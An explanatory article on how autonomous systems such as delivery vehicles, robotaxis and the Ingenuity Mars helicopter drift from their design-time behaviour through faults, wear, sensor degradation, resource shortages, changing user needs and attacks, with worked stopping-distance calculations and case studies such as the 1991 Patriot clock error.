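# How autonomous systems change in service through faults, varying resources, new user needs and cyber-attacks

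## What it means for an autonomous system to change in service

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human supervision. Examples include robotaxis, delivery drones and robots that help people in care homes. Engineers test and analyse such a system before it enters service, and their results describe its design-time behaviour, which is how it behaves at that time under the test conditions. Over years of service, its brakes wear, its battery holds less charge, its owner wants it to carry heavier loads, and attackers occasionally try to break into its software. Behavioural drift is any sudden or gradual departure from design-time behaviour during service.

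Drift can be harmless or even useful. An operator who installs a better obstacle detector on a drone also changes its behaviour, probably for the better, but the tests behind the drone's approval were run with the old detector.

Approval also covers only certain uses. The operational design domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which a system is designed and approved. For a robotaxi, it might be one part of one city, on roads below a stated speed limit, in any weather short of snow. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, observe that most automated driving systems under consideration for deployment depend on a carefully defined domain, because it keeps the task of writing a specification manageable. A specification states what the machine must do, exactly enough to build from and check against. It is hard to write even for a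 limited domain. For example, the UK Highway Code tells a driver who has overtaken to move back to the left as soon as possible but not to cut in. A programmer has to turn this rule, which learner drivers come to understand from an instructor, into distances and speeds.

Assurance is the use of tests, simulation, proof and inspection to justify confidence that a system meets its requirements. Developers often gather the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a safety case for a robotaxi, they might claim that the vehicle stops for pedestrians, split that into claims about detection and braking, and support each with test results from a particular date.

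### A guarantee with three parts

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has a compact way to show what such an argument depends on. The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published it in 1997. They separate the machine, which engineers will build, from the environment, the part of the world that matters to the project. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) places requirements in the environment. For example, the requirement that pedestrians cross unharmed concerns the street rather than the software. Zave goes further in her own account of the work, writing that for requirements the environment "is the only thing".

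University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from the 1997 paper, sorts the statements that engineers make by grammatical mood. A domain assumption is in the indicative and describes the environment as it is without the machine, or in spite of it. A requirement is in the optative, the mood of wishes, and describes the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine. A specification is a wish as well, but one that a programmer can implement directly. With W for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirements, the relation between them is

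W, S ⊢ R

The turnstile ⊢ means that the right side follows by proof from the left. If the world is as the engineers assumed and the machine meets its specification, people get what they asked for. The notation varies. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) uses K in place of W. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write D, S ⊨ R. The double turnstile means that R holds wherever D and S do.

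Zave and Jackson also required a second proof, which *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) quotes, that the specification is consistent with itself and with the environment. Without this proof, a specification that was impossible to meet could "guarantee" every requirement, because anything follows from a contradiction. Requirements engineering in this sense is complete once engineers have a suitable W and S. The proof that W and S guarantee R stays valid after that, but its premises may become false, and people may no longer want R.

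For a small driverless vehicle that delivers parcels, R requires that it stop before it reaches anything in its path. S specifies how far away it detects obstacles, and how quickly and how hard it brakes. W includes the assumption that the road gives the tyres enough grip.

The machine can stop meeting S. Engineers distinguish three terms that everyday speech mixes up. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that others then see. For example, a cracked wheel-speed sensor is a fault, the low speed value it leaves in the computer's memory is an error, and the late braking that follows is a failure.

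The world can also stop matching W while the machine works perfectly and its maintenance log records no faults. For example, wet leaves may cover the road, or people may start riding a new kind of low electric scooter. Some of the assumptions in W are about how other people behave. The Highway Code asks drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, and Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that turning this rule into a specification requires assumptions about what the other drivers will do. If those drivers do something else, the whole system may no longer be safe.

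People may also want a different R. For example, residents of a street with a school may ask for five metres of clearance where any clearance was enough before. The vehicle and the street have not changed, but the old guarantee no longer covers what people want. As Abeywickrama and colleagues note, a fall in users' trust may mean the system has to behave differently even if it is perfectly safe, and a change that engineers need to make for other reasons may reduce trust.

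The guarantee can break in any of these three places, and one cause can affect more than one of them. An attacker, for example, can break S by altering the vehicle's software or W by altering a road sign. The right repair depends on what broke. Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish revising the machine, restating the requirement, and writing down unstated assumptions, which defines the limits of the operational design domain more exactly. This last repair improves the argument but doesn't change the vehicle. If fog was previously treated as a hazard and is now excluded from the domain, something or somebody has to keep the vehicle out of it.

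### How behaviour changes when the code does not

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. In a pedestrian detector, training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit a collection of example images. These numbers may then stay fixed for the life of the vehicle, so the same image always gives the same answer. Such a detector can begin to miss more pedestrians from one week to the next even though nobody has modified it.

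This is possible because an error rate is an average over the images the detector receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it misses 1 adult in 1,000 and 1 small child in 50. On streets where children are 5% of pedestrians, it misses about 2 people in 1,000. On streets where half the pedestrians are children, it misses about 10 in 1,000, five times as many, even though its code and trained parameters are the same. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data that trained a learned component and the data it now receives. In a second form of shift, the inputs look the same but mean something else. For example, a person at the kerb used to wait for the delivery vehicle to pass, but now steps out because they have learned that it always stops.

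Bennaceur and colleagues show how uneven a detector's performance can be. They joined a learned pedestrian detector to a conventional braking controller in a driving simulator, and used a search program to generate scenes that varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and crossing direction. The vehicle failed to brake properly in some scenes with small children, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. They treated extreme fog as a sign that the stated assumptions needed tighter bounds. The experiment did not vary the date, so it demonstrates sensitivity to the scene rather than drift. However, a vehicle in service will meet more of these scenes if its route changes to pass a school, or when the weather worsens in November.

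The left-to-right result is the most revealing, because hardly any engineer would think to write "pedestrians cross from the right" into W. A training set contains unstated assumptions about the world, so it is hard to know when the world has stopped matching them. Some components also keep learning in service, such as those in experimental drones that learn to land in uncertain winds. Their trained numbers change, so the same image or gust may get a different response next month.

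### Tempo and intention

Change happens at different paces. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a powered mobility device for children with disabilities. As a child's motor and mental skills develop, the right kind and amount of help changes, and a model of the child that was accurate last year is wrong now. The researchers say that drift in such models can be sudden, gradual or recurring, and the same terms apply to other parts of a system. A stone cracks a lens in an instant, brake pads thin over months, and low winter sun comes back every year. Scheduled replacement can deal with worn pads but can't prevent a cracked lens. Recurring change is a particular problem for learned components because retraining a detector on January's images may make it worse in July, an effect that *The vision of self-evolving computing systems* describes as catastrophic forgetting.

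Change is planned when somebody decides on it. The international standard for software maintenance, ISO/IEC 14764, divides such changes into corrective ones that fix bugs, adaptive ones that respond to a new environment or requirement, perfective ones that improve the program, and preventive ones that avert future problems. Wear, weather and attacks are unplanned, at least from the operator's side. An unplanned change can still be fully anticipated by the designers, as brake wear is, while a planned software update may have side effects that nobody anticipated. *The vision of self-evolving computing systems* defines the operational domain as the range of changes the builders anticipated, which a well-made system can handle alone. Changes outside that domain still require people to redesign something.

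### Where the question comes from

The oldest strand of this research is the study of ordinary software. *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* recounts how data from a 1968 study led Meir Lehman to examine the growth of IBM's operating system OS/360 and, over the next twenty years, to formulate eight "laws" of software evolution. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, distinguishes programs that need never change from those that must. A program that computes a mathematically defined result is right or wrong once and for all, whereas one that carries out a human activity becomes part of the world it models and alters that world, as the delivery vehicle alters the habits of people at the kerb. Under the law of continuing change, as Lehman worded it in 1996, such a program "must be continually adapted else it becomes progressively less satisfactory". Lehman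 worked from few systems and reworded his laws more than once, and later studies of open-source software found evidence against some of them, although the law of continuing change has held up well.

Lehman expected people to adapt systems. In 2001 IBM proposed that computers do part of this work themselves, an idea it called autonomic computing. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes systems that keep working through changes in components, workloads, demands and outside conditions, and through failures "both innocent and malicious". These roughly correspond to faults, varying resources, new user needs and cyber-attacks. The paper focuses on data centres, where a bad adjustment can often be reversed, whereas a vehicle in traffic cannot undo a collision. In the paper's example, an accounting system installs an upgrade, tests find faulty output within minutes,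 and the system goes back to the old version.

The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme considered change in service for machines that act in public, through a central hub and six research projects on resilience, trust, functionality, verifiability, security, and governance and regulation. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, a roadmap by Abeywickrama and colleagues, came out of a programme workshop in September 2021. It states that "Every typical AS [autonomous system] undergoes changes over its lifetime" that take it beyond the range of operation in its first specification. It also finds that most conventional processes assume fixed requirements that engineers can define completely and precisely before operation begins. The standards it reviews for airborne systems proceed from requirements through design and implementation to testing and then deployment, and none of them covered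 the machine-learning flight systems then in development. The roadmap calls for certification that continues while the system runs.

The TAS Functionality Node at Bristol studied only "evolving functionality". According to its closing statement after three years, a system's capacity to change affects specification, design, verification and regulation. These findings are the considered judgement of specialists. The roadmap gives no figures for how many deployed systems changed, or by how much, and its assessment of the standards dates from 2022.

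### The stopping margin of a delivery vehicle

A small calculation makes the causes of change comparable. The stopping margin M of the delivery vehicle is the distance at which it detects an obstacle minus the distance it needs to stop:

M = D − (v·t + v²/2a)

Here D is the detection distance, v the speed, t the reaction time between detection and braking, and a the braking deceleration. The vehicle covers v·t during the reaction time. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives a braking distance of v²/2a. The formula assumes a level road, steady braking and a stationary obstacle.

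All the numbers are invented. With D = 15 m, v = 8 m/s (about 29 km/h), t = 0.3 s and a = 4 m/s², the vehicle travels 2.4 m before it brakes and 8 m while it brakes. It needs 10.4 m to stop, so M = 4.6 m. For each term, the table gives the value at which the margin falls to zero if the other terms stay the same, and examples of what can change that term.

| Term | Baseline | M = 0 at | Faults | Short resources | New user needs | Attacks |
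|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15 m | 10.4 m | dirty or misaligned sensor | sensor on reduced power | streets with more blind corners | blinded sensor |
| v | 8 m/s | 9.8 m/s | speed sensor that reads low | lost link to speed-limit data | faster deliveries | falsified speed limit |
| t | 0.3 s | 0.875 s | software that slows as it runs | overloaded processor | extra functions on the same computer | hostile program that occupies the processor |
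| a | 4 m/s² | 2.54 m/s² | worn brakes | weak supply to electric brakes | heavier parcels | altered brake commands |

The margin is most sensitive to speed. Any one of these changes would use it up: a 23% rise in speed, a 31% fall in detection distance, a 37% fall in braking, or a near tripling of the reaction time. A new requirement may change none of these quantities and only raise the required margin. This vehicle would fail the residents' five-metre requirement on the day of its approval, though slowing it to 7.8 m/s would meet the requirement.

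Weather and road surface also affect D and a, but they don't fit in any of the four columns of causes. Braking of 3 m/s² reduces the margin to 1.9 m whether the pads are worn or the road is covered in wet leaves, but new pads restore the margin only if worn pads caused the loss.

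## Faults in hardware, sensors and long-running software

In an autonomous system, the effects of a fault often appear far from its source. For example, a scratched lens can lead to a collision even when the brakes work perfectly.

### The path from fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defined fault, error and failure for computing in general, and classified security threats in the same scheme as accidents. *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie's slides based on that paper, links the three terms in a chain. A fault that is activated produces an error, an error that propagates produces a failure, and the failure causes a fault in whatever depends on the failed part. A fault may lie dormant for years before it is activated. For example, a mistake in code that runs only below freezing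 has no effect until the first frost.

Most autonomous vehicles work in four stages. Sensors measure the surroundings, perception software turns the measurements into a list of objects, planning software chooses a path and speed, and actuators such as brakes and motors carry out the plan. If grit scratches the lens of the delivery vehicle's camera, the blurred image can cause the perception software to leave a pedestrian off its list. The planner then treats the road as empty and holds the speed at 8 m/s, so the brakes receive no command. An investigator who examined only the planner and the brakes would find no fault.

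NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes a fault on Ingenuity, the small helicopter that flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024. Its navigation camera took 30 pictures of the ground per second. For each picture, the software predicted where rocks and sand ripples should appear at the timestamped moment, compared this with where they did appear, and used the difference to correct its estimate of the helicopter's motion. About 54 seconds into the sixth flight, a glitch lost one picture and left every later picture with the wrong timestamp. At the flight's speed of 4 m/s, a timestamp error of one frame would have put these features 13 cm from their predicted positions on the ground.

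Ingenuity's software kept correcting for movement that had not happened, so the helicopter swung back and forth, tilted by more than 20 degrees and drew spikes of power. It still landed safely within about 5 m of its target. Its engineers had designed the flight controller to tolerate timing errors. They had also programmed it to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent, so the swinging stopped before touchdown.

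### Why a learned detector gives no warning

Faults in simple sensors are often easy to detect. If a brake-pedal sensor normally puts out between 0.5 and 4.5 volts, a broken wire gives 0 volts, which the computer can recognise as a fault. A learned object detector, however, accepts any grid of numbers of the right size as an image and returns a list of objects. An empty list can mean that the street is empty or that mud covers the lens.

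The detector's confidence scores don't resolve this. Suppose its internal scores for one patch of an image are 1 for pedestrian, 0 for cyclist and 4 for background. A standard function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving background 94%. The percentages always add up to 100 across the labels the designers provided, and "lens covered" is usually not one of them. A smear on the lens can make a person look like a smooth grey patch. If such patches in the training images were nearly always road or wall, the detector will label this one as background with high confidence.

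Faults can also cause sensors to register objects that do not exist. For example, radar reflections that take more than one path can produce ghost targets, and the vehicle may brake for them. Developers can train a detector to recognise a dirty lens or add a separate check of image quality, but they have to anticipate the problem.

### Wear and the hazard rate

Brake pads, bearings, motors and the rotating parts of some sensors wear with use. Engineers describe the risk with a hazard rate, which is the chance of failure per kilometre or per hour for a part that has survived so far. The Weibull distribution, named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull, gives a widely used formula for it:

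h(t) = (k/λ) · (t/λ)^(k−1)

Here t is the part's age, λ is the age by which about 63% of parts have failed, and k controls how the hazard changes with age. When k is below 1 the hazard falls with age, as in a batch whose badly made parts fail early. When k equals 1 the hazard is constant, which suits accidents such as a stone hitting a lens. When k is above 1 the hazard rises, as it does for parts that wear out. The share of parts still working at age t is exp(−(t/λ)^k).

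As an example with invented values, suppose brake pads have k = 3 and λ = 40,000 km. Their hazard is 0.47% per 1,000 km at 10,000 km and 4.2% per 1,000 km at 30,000 km, so tripling the age multiplies the hazard by nine. About 34% of pads fail before 30,000 km. If the operator fits new pads every 10,000 km, the chance of a failure over the same 30,000 km drops to about 4.6%. Early replacement helps only because k is above 1. When k is 1, a new part is as likely to fail as an old one, and when k is below 1, the new part is more likely to fail.

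Values of k and λ hold only for the conditions in which engineers measured them. NASA planned up to five flights of the Ingenuity helicopter in the Martian spring, but it was still in use the following winter. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* explains that dust and short days then left it with too little energy to heat itself overnight. Its electronics cooled to about −80 °C, beyond the design limits of many components, and the daily swing in temperature added stresses that can break parts. A hazard rate measured in spring conditions would have been of little use in predicting when those parts would fail.

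The Weibull formula also treats a part as either working or failed, but brakes can weaken gradually. If wear lowers the delivery vehicle's deceleration from 4 to 3.5 m/s², its braking distance grows from 8 to 9.1 m and its stopping margin shrinks by nearly a quarter, from 4.6 to 3.5 m. The pads would still count as sound if the maintenance manual allows any deceleration above 3 m/s².

### Dirty and misaligned sensors

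A vehicle's external sensors are exposed to dirt and vibration from the road. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software, and "synergistic" faults, in which several causes act together. ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, counts a fading laser diode as a fault but not fog. Fog falls under another international standard, ISO 21448, which covers the limits of systems that work as designed. This division roughly follows Zave and Jackson's distinction between the machine and its environment. The detector receives bad data in both cases, and Possenti and colleagues call both faults.

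Engineers study the effects of faults by fault injection, introducing a fault on purpose and watching what happens. Possenti and colleagues describe several earlier tools that targeted complete driving systems. AVFI put faults into the sensor inputs, neural networks, hardware and software of a simulated car, and DriveFI searched industry-grade driving software for the faults that most affected safety. Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit that covers sensors in finer detail, with 94 routines for degrading camera, lidar and radar data, each at four levels of severity. They illustrate it with sample images and scans but don't measure how many objects a detector then misses.

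Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*. BEVFusion is an existing detector that combines camera images and lidar points into one overhead map. They ran it on nuScenes, a public collection of street recordings from Boston and Singapore, and degraded the data without retraining the detector. They blurred parts of the camera images in patterns taken from real soiled cameras, to imitate dirty lenses, and deleted a random share of the lidar points. They scored the results by mean average precision, which rises to a maximum of 100 as a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones.

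| Lidar points removed | Lidar alone | Lidar with clean cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 70% | 54.7 | 62.9 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

The lidar-only detector's score fell by about 8 points with the first 60% of the laser points missing, and by almost 23 more with the next 30% missing. Distant objects are affected most, because they return few laser points to begin with. In one scene with 90% of the laser points missing, the detector did not detect an object until five samples later, when the object was closer. At the dataset's rate of two samples per second, that is a delay of 2.5 seconds, in which the delivery vehicle would travel 20 m.

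In the stopping calculation, this kind of loss shortens the detection distance D. If dirt reduces D from 15 to 13 m, the margin falls from 4.6 to 2.6 m. That is a bigger loss than the worn brakes caused by reducing a from 4 to 3.5, even though D and a each fell by about 13%.

Dirt on the camera cut the camera-only score from 35.6 to 20.9, but when the camera was combined with a clean lidar, the score fell only from 68.5 to 65.7. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods for combining sensors can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, so a vehicle may drive for months with a nearly useless camera and depend entirely on its lidar.

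These scores are limited evidence about vehicles in service. Random deletion thins the points evenly in all directions, but a patch of mud removes every point in one direction only. A vehicle could detect nothing on its left side and still have a reasonable average score. The experiment also used recordings, so it did not measure how often vehicles would collide. Physical tests exist but are small. *AVD* (2026) exposed the lidar of a remotely operated wheelchair to real water mist, airborne dust and a film over the sensor's opening, in 50 recordings at distances of about 0.1 to 1 m. It measures the share of valid laser returns that remain, which is weaker evidence than whether objects are detected.

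Sharp thresholds also appear when a vehicle uses lidar to work out its position. In simulations for *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation* (2025), one lidar model stayed stable under light and moderate degradation, but under extreme degradation its error jumped from 0.16 m to between 4 and 7 m. Dirt that builds up steadily can therefore have little visible effect for a long time before it causes very large errors.

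Calibration drift affects sensors that are clean and working. To combine a camera with a lidar, the software needs the exact position and angle of one relative to the other. Engineers usually estimate these once and treat them as constant, as *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) points out, but vibration and repeated heating and cooling move the sensors. If the camera turns by half a degree, an object 15 m away appears 13 cm to one side. At two degrees the shift is 52 cm, about the width of a person, so the software may match a pedestrian's image to the laser points from the wall beside them.

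*MambaFusion* (2026) tested the effect of camera drift by rotating the camera positions in software. At half a degree, which it describes as a realistic amount of drift in the field, a detector without special protection kept 96.7% of its normal performance. A module that realigns the two sets of data raised this to 98.1% and helped more at larger angles. Small drift therefore has little effect on average detection scores, as long as somebody recalibrates the sensors before it grows.

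### Silent errors in processors

A processor can get a calculation wrong without any sign of an error, and the software then continues with the wrong result. Engineers call this silent data corruption. A charged particle from space may flip a single bit once, or a manufacturing defect may make one processor core give wrong answers for certain inputs, perhaps only when the core is hot.

The effect depends on which bit changes. Computers commonly store a distance in 32 bits, of which one gives the sign, eight give a power of two and 23 give the digits. A distance of 15 m is 1.875 × 2³. Flipping the last of the 23 digit bits changes the distance by about a millionth of a metre. Flipping the lowest bit of the power turns 2³ into 2⁴, which doubles the distance to 30 m.

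If the delivery vehicle measures distance ten times a second, a single flip delays its response by at most a tenth of a second, or 0.8 m of travel, because the next reading corrects the error. A permanent defect is worse. If a faulty core always sets that bit to 1, every distance from 8 m up to 16 m doubles, while distances from 4 m up to 8 m stay correct because the bit is already 1. A vehicle programmed to brake for anything within 15 m would not respond to an obstacle until it was 8 m away. The vehicle would then travel 2.4 m before braking and hit the obstacle at about 4.4 m/s (16 km/h).

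Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data and can repair a bit that flips in storage. It does not detect arithmetic errors, because the wrong result is stored with valid check bits. Some safety computers therefore run the same instructions on two cores and compare the results. This detects a fault in one core but not a programming mistake, which both cores repeat.

In 2021 engineers at Google and Facebook reported silent errors in their data centres, and those at Google estimated a few defective cores per several thousand machines. This rate may not hold for vehicle computers, which differ from servers in design, temperature and age. Data-centre operators can also compare results across thousands of machines, while a single vehicle can compare results only if its designers built in a second calculation.

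### Errors that grow with running time

Software does not wear out, but a running program can accumulate small errors or use up its memory, which engineers call software ageing. For example, a program that fails to release 2 megabytes of memory per hour uses up a spare gigabyte in about three weeks. The computer may slow down before it crashes. If this raises the delivery vehicle's reaction time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, its margin falls to 3 m. A restart clears the problem, but a one-afternoon test will not reveal it.

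On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an incoming Scud missile, which struck a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office's audit *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software converted the count to seconds using 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The software cut the value off to fit the register, which made it about 0.000000095 seconds too small. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths, and the error grows to 0.34 seconds, which matches the 0.3433 seconds in the audit.

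That was long enough for the system to lose a missile. After the radar first detected an object, the software predicted where it would appear next and processed only the signals from that region, called the range gate. GAO lists a shift in the gate of 55 m after 8 hours, 137 m after 20 hours and 687 m after 100 hours. Army officials said that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached half of the gate's width, which happened at about 20 hours. These figures imply a gate about 275 m wide, so at Dhahran the gate's centre was two and a half gate widths from the missile. The 687 m shift also implies a missile speed of 2,000 m/s. At the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 m/s) that GAO gives elsewhere in the audit, the shift would be about 575 m, which is still far more than half of the gate's width.

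The rounding fault was already in the software, and longer use activated it. The Patriot's designers expected it to move often, run for a few hours at each site and shoot at aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2. In the Gulf it stood in fixed positions, ran for days and faced missiles flying at Mach 5. In terms of the guarantee W, S ⊢ R, the designers relied on an assumption of short running times that the users did not share.

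On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the US project office received data that Israeli operators had recorded from their own Patriots, showing a 20% shift after 8 hours. US commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. The project office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times", but did not say how long that was, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough for the shift to matter. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Operators could have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds by switching the system off and on.

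### Flying without a sensor

A system can sometimes keep operating with its remaining parts after a fault, if engineers have prepared for it. In 2022, the team running the Ingenuity helicopter found during checks before its 29th flight that the inclinometer had stopped working. The inclinometer's two accelerometers measured the direction of gravity before take-off, and the navigation software used this to calculate the helicopter's tilt on the ground. The software did not use the inclinometer in flight but could not start properly without it. NASA's account describes the risks of the cold nights but does not say that cold caused the fault.

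When the inclinometer on the Mars helicopter Ingenuity failed, engineers used the accelerometers that tracked its motion in flight instead. These were less accurate for measuring tilt at rest, but the team judged them accurate enough for a safe take-off. Engineers had written a software patch for this failure before the helicopter reached Mars. The patch replaced the dead sensor's meaningless data with accelerometer data in the same format, which left the navigation software unchanged. According to Space Explored's *Ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* (2022), controllers confirmed that the patch worked, and the helicopter then flew 179 m in just over a minute.

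The repair depended on a backup source of the same information and on people who could test the patch before the next flight. A delivery vehicle that loses a sensor in traffic must respond within seconds, using whatever its designers already installed.

Ingenuity flew until January 2024 and completed 72 flights. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) attributes its end to a probable navigation error rather than to the dead sensor. Engineers had designed the navigation system for flat, pebbly ground, but on the last flight the helicopter was over steep sand ripples with few features to track. In the most likely scenario, the camera worked, but the helicopter misjudged its speed, landed hard and broke its rotor blades. The investigators could not rule out other explanations.

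## Shortages of energy, computing time, communications and human help

An autonomous system can perform worse even when every part of it works. Its computer may need longer to process a crowded street than an empty one, its radio link may weaken between tall buildings, and the people who help it remotely may all be busy. These resources vary by the minute. Some also decline over years, as batteries age and successive software updates use more of the same processor's capacity.

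### Computing time

The delivery vehicle in the running example takes 0.3 seconds to react. If other programs compete for its processor and double that to 0.6 seconds, it travels 4.8 m instead of 2.4 m before braking, and its stopping margin falls from 4.6 m to 2.2 m.

*Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) measured how long neural networks for driving take to process an image. Most of the tests ran on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer with the same chip as one of Nvidia's computers for cars. PINet, a network that finds lane markings, took about 150 milliseconds on average and 300 at worst, although its code and trained parameters did not change.

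Much of this variation came from the images. PINet first picks out pixels that may belong to a marking and then groups them into lanes, so an image with more candidate pixels takes longer. In Faster R-CNN, an object detector that also works in two stages, the time spent on the last step rose with the number of objects found (correlation 0.98). A detector of this type is therefore slowest on busy streets, where a late reaction is most dangerous.

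Competition between programs can also make running times less predictable. When YOLOv3, a one-stage object detector, ran alone, the standard deviation of its running time was 2% of the average. This rose to about 15% when a second neural network ran on the same computer.

Processing time alone can mislead engineers, since it can fall when a system is detecting less. When Liu and colleagues added artificial rain to the street images, PINet's average processing time fell from 229 milliseconds in dry conditions to 190 in the heaviest rain, because the network found fewer possible lanes.

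A system can be safe on average and still be dangerous in its slowest cases. Suppose the delivery vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds 95% of the time and in 0.9 seconds the other 5% (these numbers are invented). Its average reaction time is 0.33 seconds, which gives a margin of 4.4 m. When it takes 0.9 seconds, the margin is −0.2 m and the vehicle hits the obstacle.

Engineers of safety-critical systems often set each task's deadline from the longest running time they have observed, which wastes capacity when most runs finish much sooner. For LaneNet, a lane-finding network, Liu and colleagues reported a longest time of 340 milliseconds, but more than 95% of runs finished within 160. A designer who reserves less time can fit more functions on the same computer but has to accept some missed deadlines.

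When the software misses a deadline, the vehicle acts on old information. If a camera delivers ten images a second and the detector needs 300 milliseconds for each, software that tries to process every image keeps up with only about a third of them, so it falls about two-thirds of a second further behind for every second of driving. Designers usually avoid this growing delay by keeping only the newest image, which leaves the vehicle with about three usable images a second.

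A run could also take longer than the longest one observed, because Liu and colleagues drew their street images from a set of 1,800, and a street could be busier than any in that set. Newer chips run the same networks faster, but speed alone may not eliminate the slow runs. Even on a workstation with far more computing power than the Jetson, a small share of runs took much longer than the rest.

### Heat and energy

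Thermal throttling lowers a processor's clock speed when it gets too hot, to prevent damage. A network that takes 150 milliseconds at full speed takes about 250 when the clock runs at 60%. Liu and colleagues switched off automatic changes of clock speed and ran the computer at its highest setting, so their figures exclude this delay. The processor in a vehicle tested on mild mornings may not throttle until the first heatwave. As dust builds up in the cooling fan, throttling starts at lower air temperatures each year.

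As batteries age, they hold less energy, and their internal resistance rises, which limits the power they can deliver at any moment. The loss of capacity shortens journeys. Suppose a new drone can fly for 30 minutes and its longest delivery takes 24, which leaves six minutes in reserve for wind or a blocked landing site. Once the battery has lost 20% of its capacity, the same delivery leaves no reserve.

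Higher resistance can cause trouble while the battery still holds plenty of charge. The voltage that a battery delivers is

V = V₀ − I·R

where V₀ is its voltage at rest, I the current and R the internal resistance. With invented values of 48 volts, 100 amperes and 0.05 ohms, the electronics receive 43 volts. If ageing doubles the resistance, they receive 38. A computer that shuts down below 40 volts would then fail during a steep climb, when the motors draw the most current, and start normally on level ground afterwards. Cold also raises the resistance, so the fault may appear in winter and disappear in spring.

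Designers can save energy by running a system in a lower-power mode, with a slower processor, fewer images per second or weaker laser pulses, but this changes how the system behaves. If the delivery vehicle's sensor on reduced power detects obstacles at 12 m instead of 15 m, the margin at 8 m/s falls to 1.6 m. The vehicle can compensate by slowing to 6 m/s. It then needs only 6.3 m to stop, which leaves a margin of 5.7 m, more than it had at 8 m/s on full power. However, the trip takes a third longer, and the computer and sensors draw power throughout.

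An electric vehicle uses power even when stationary, which is easy to overlook because people usually think of its range in kilometres. On 4 July 2026, dozens of robotaxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show in San Francisco, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Several ran out of charge. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that these cars had drained their batteries while idling and then blocked traffic for hours. In an invented example, a car whose computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts would use 12 kilowatt-hours in four hours without moving, enough to drive about 60 km.

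### Connections and remote computers

Many autonomous vehicles use a mobile network to receive map changes, report problems and get advice from people. Hills, tunnels, crowded networks and jamming can slow or cut the connection. A vehicle that loses the connection may continue with out-of-date information. For example, if the delivery vehicle doesn't receive notice of a temporary limit of 5 m/s outside a school, it will carry on at 8 m/s.

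Even a good connection is too slow for remote emergency braking. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay between a car and its remote assistants as 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. Suppose a remote assistant had to brake the delivery vehicle and needed one second to decide. With a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction and the vehicle's own 0.3 seconds, the total reaction time would be 1.6 seconds and the margin would be −5.8 m.

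Waymo's assistants therefore answer questions from the car's software instead of driving the car themselves. The software can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey opened an inquiry into remote assistance at seven companies. His office reported that delays varied between companies and that each company appeared to decide for itself how much delay was unsafe. All the companies claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office noted that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car cast doubt on this.

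Some autonomous systems are software agents with no vehicle, such as programs that book travel or repair code. An agent like this may send every decision to a language model in a distant data centre. When demand is high, the answers come late or not at all. If 1% of requests fail and a task needs 40 of them, about a third of tasks will have at least one failure. Depending on its design, the agent may try again, which adds to the load, or continue without the result of a check that it was supposed to make. The data centre's operator can also pass requests to a smaller model at busy times, which keeps the answers prompt but may make them worse.

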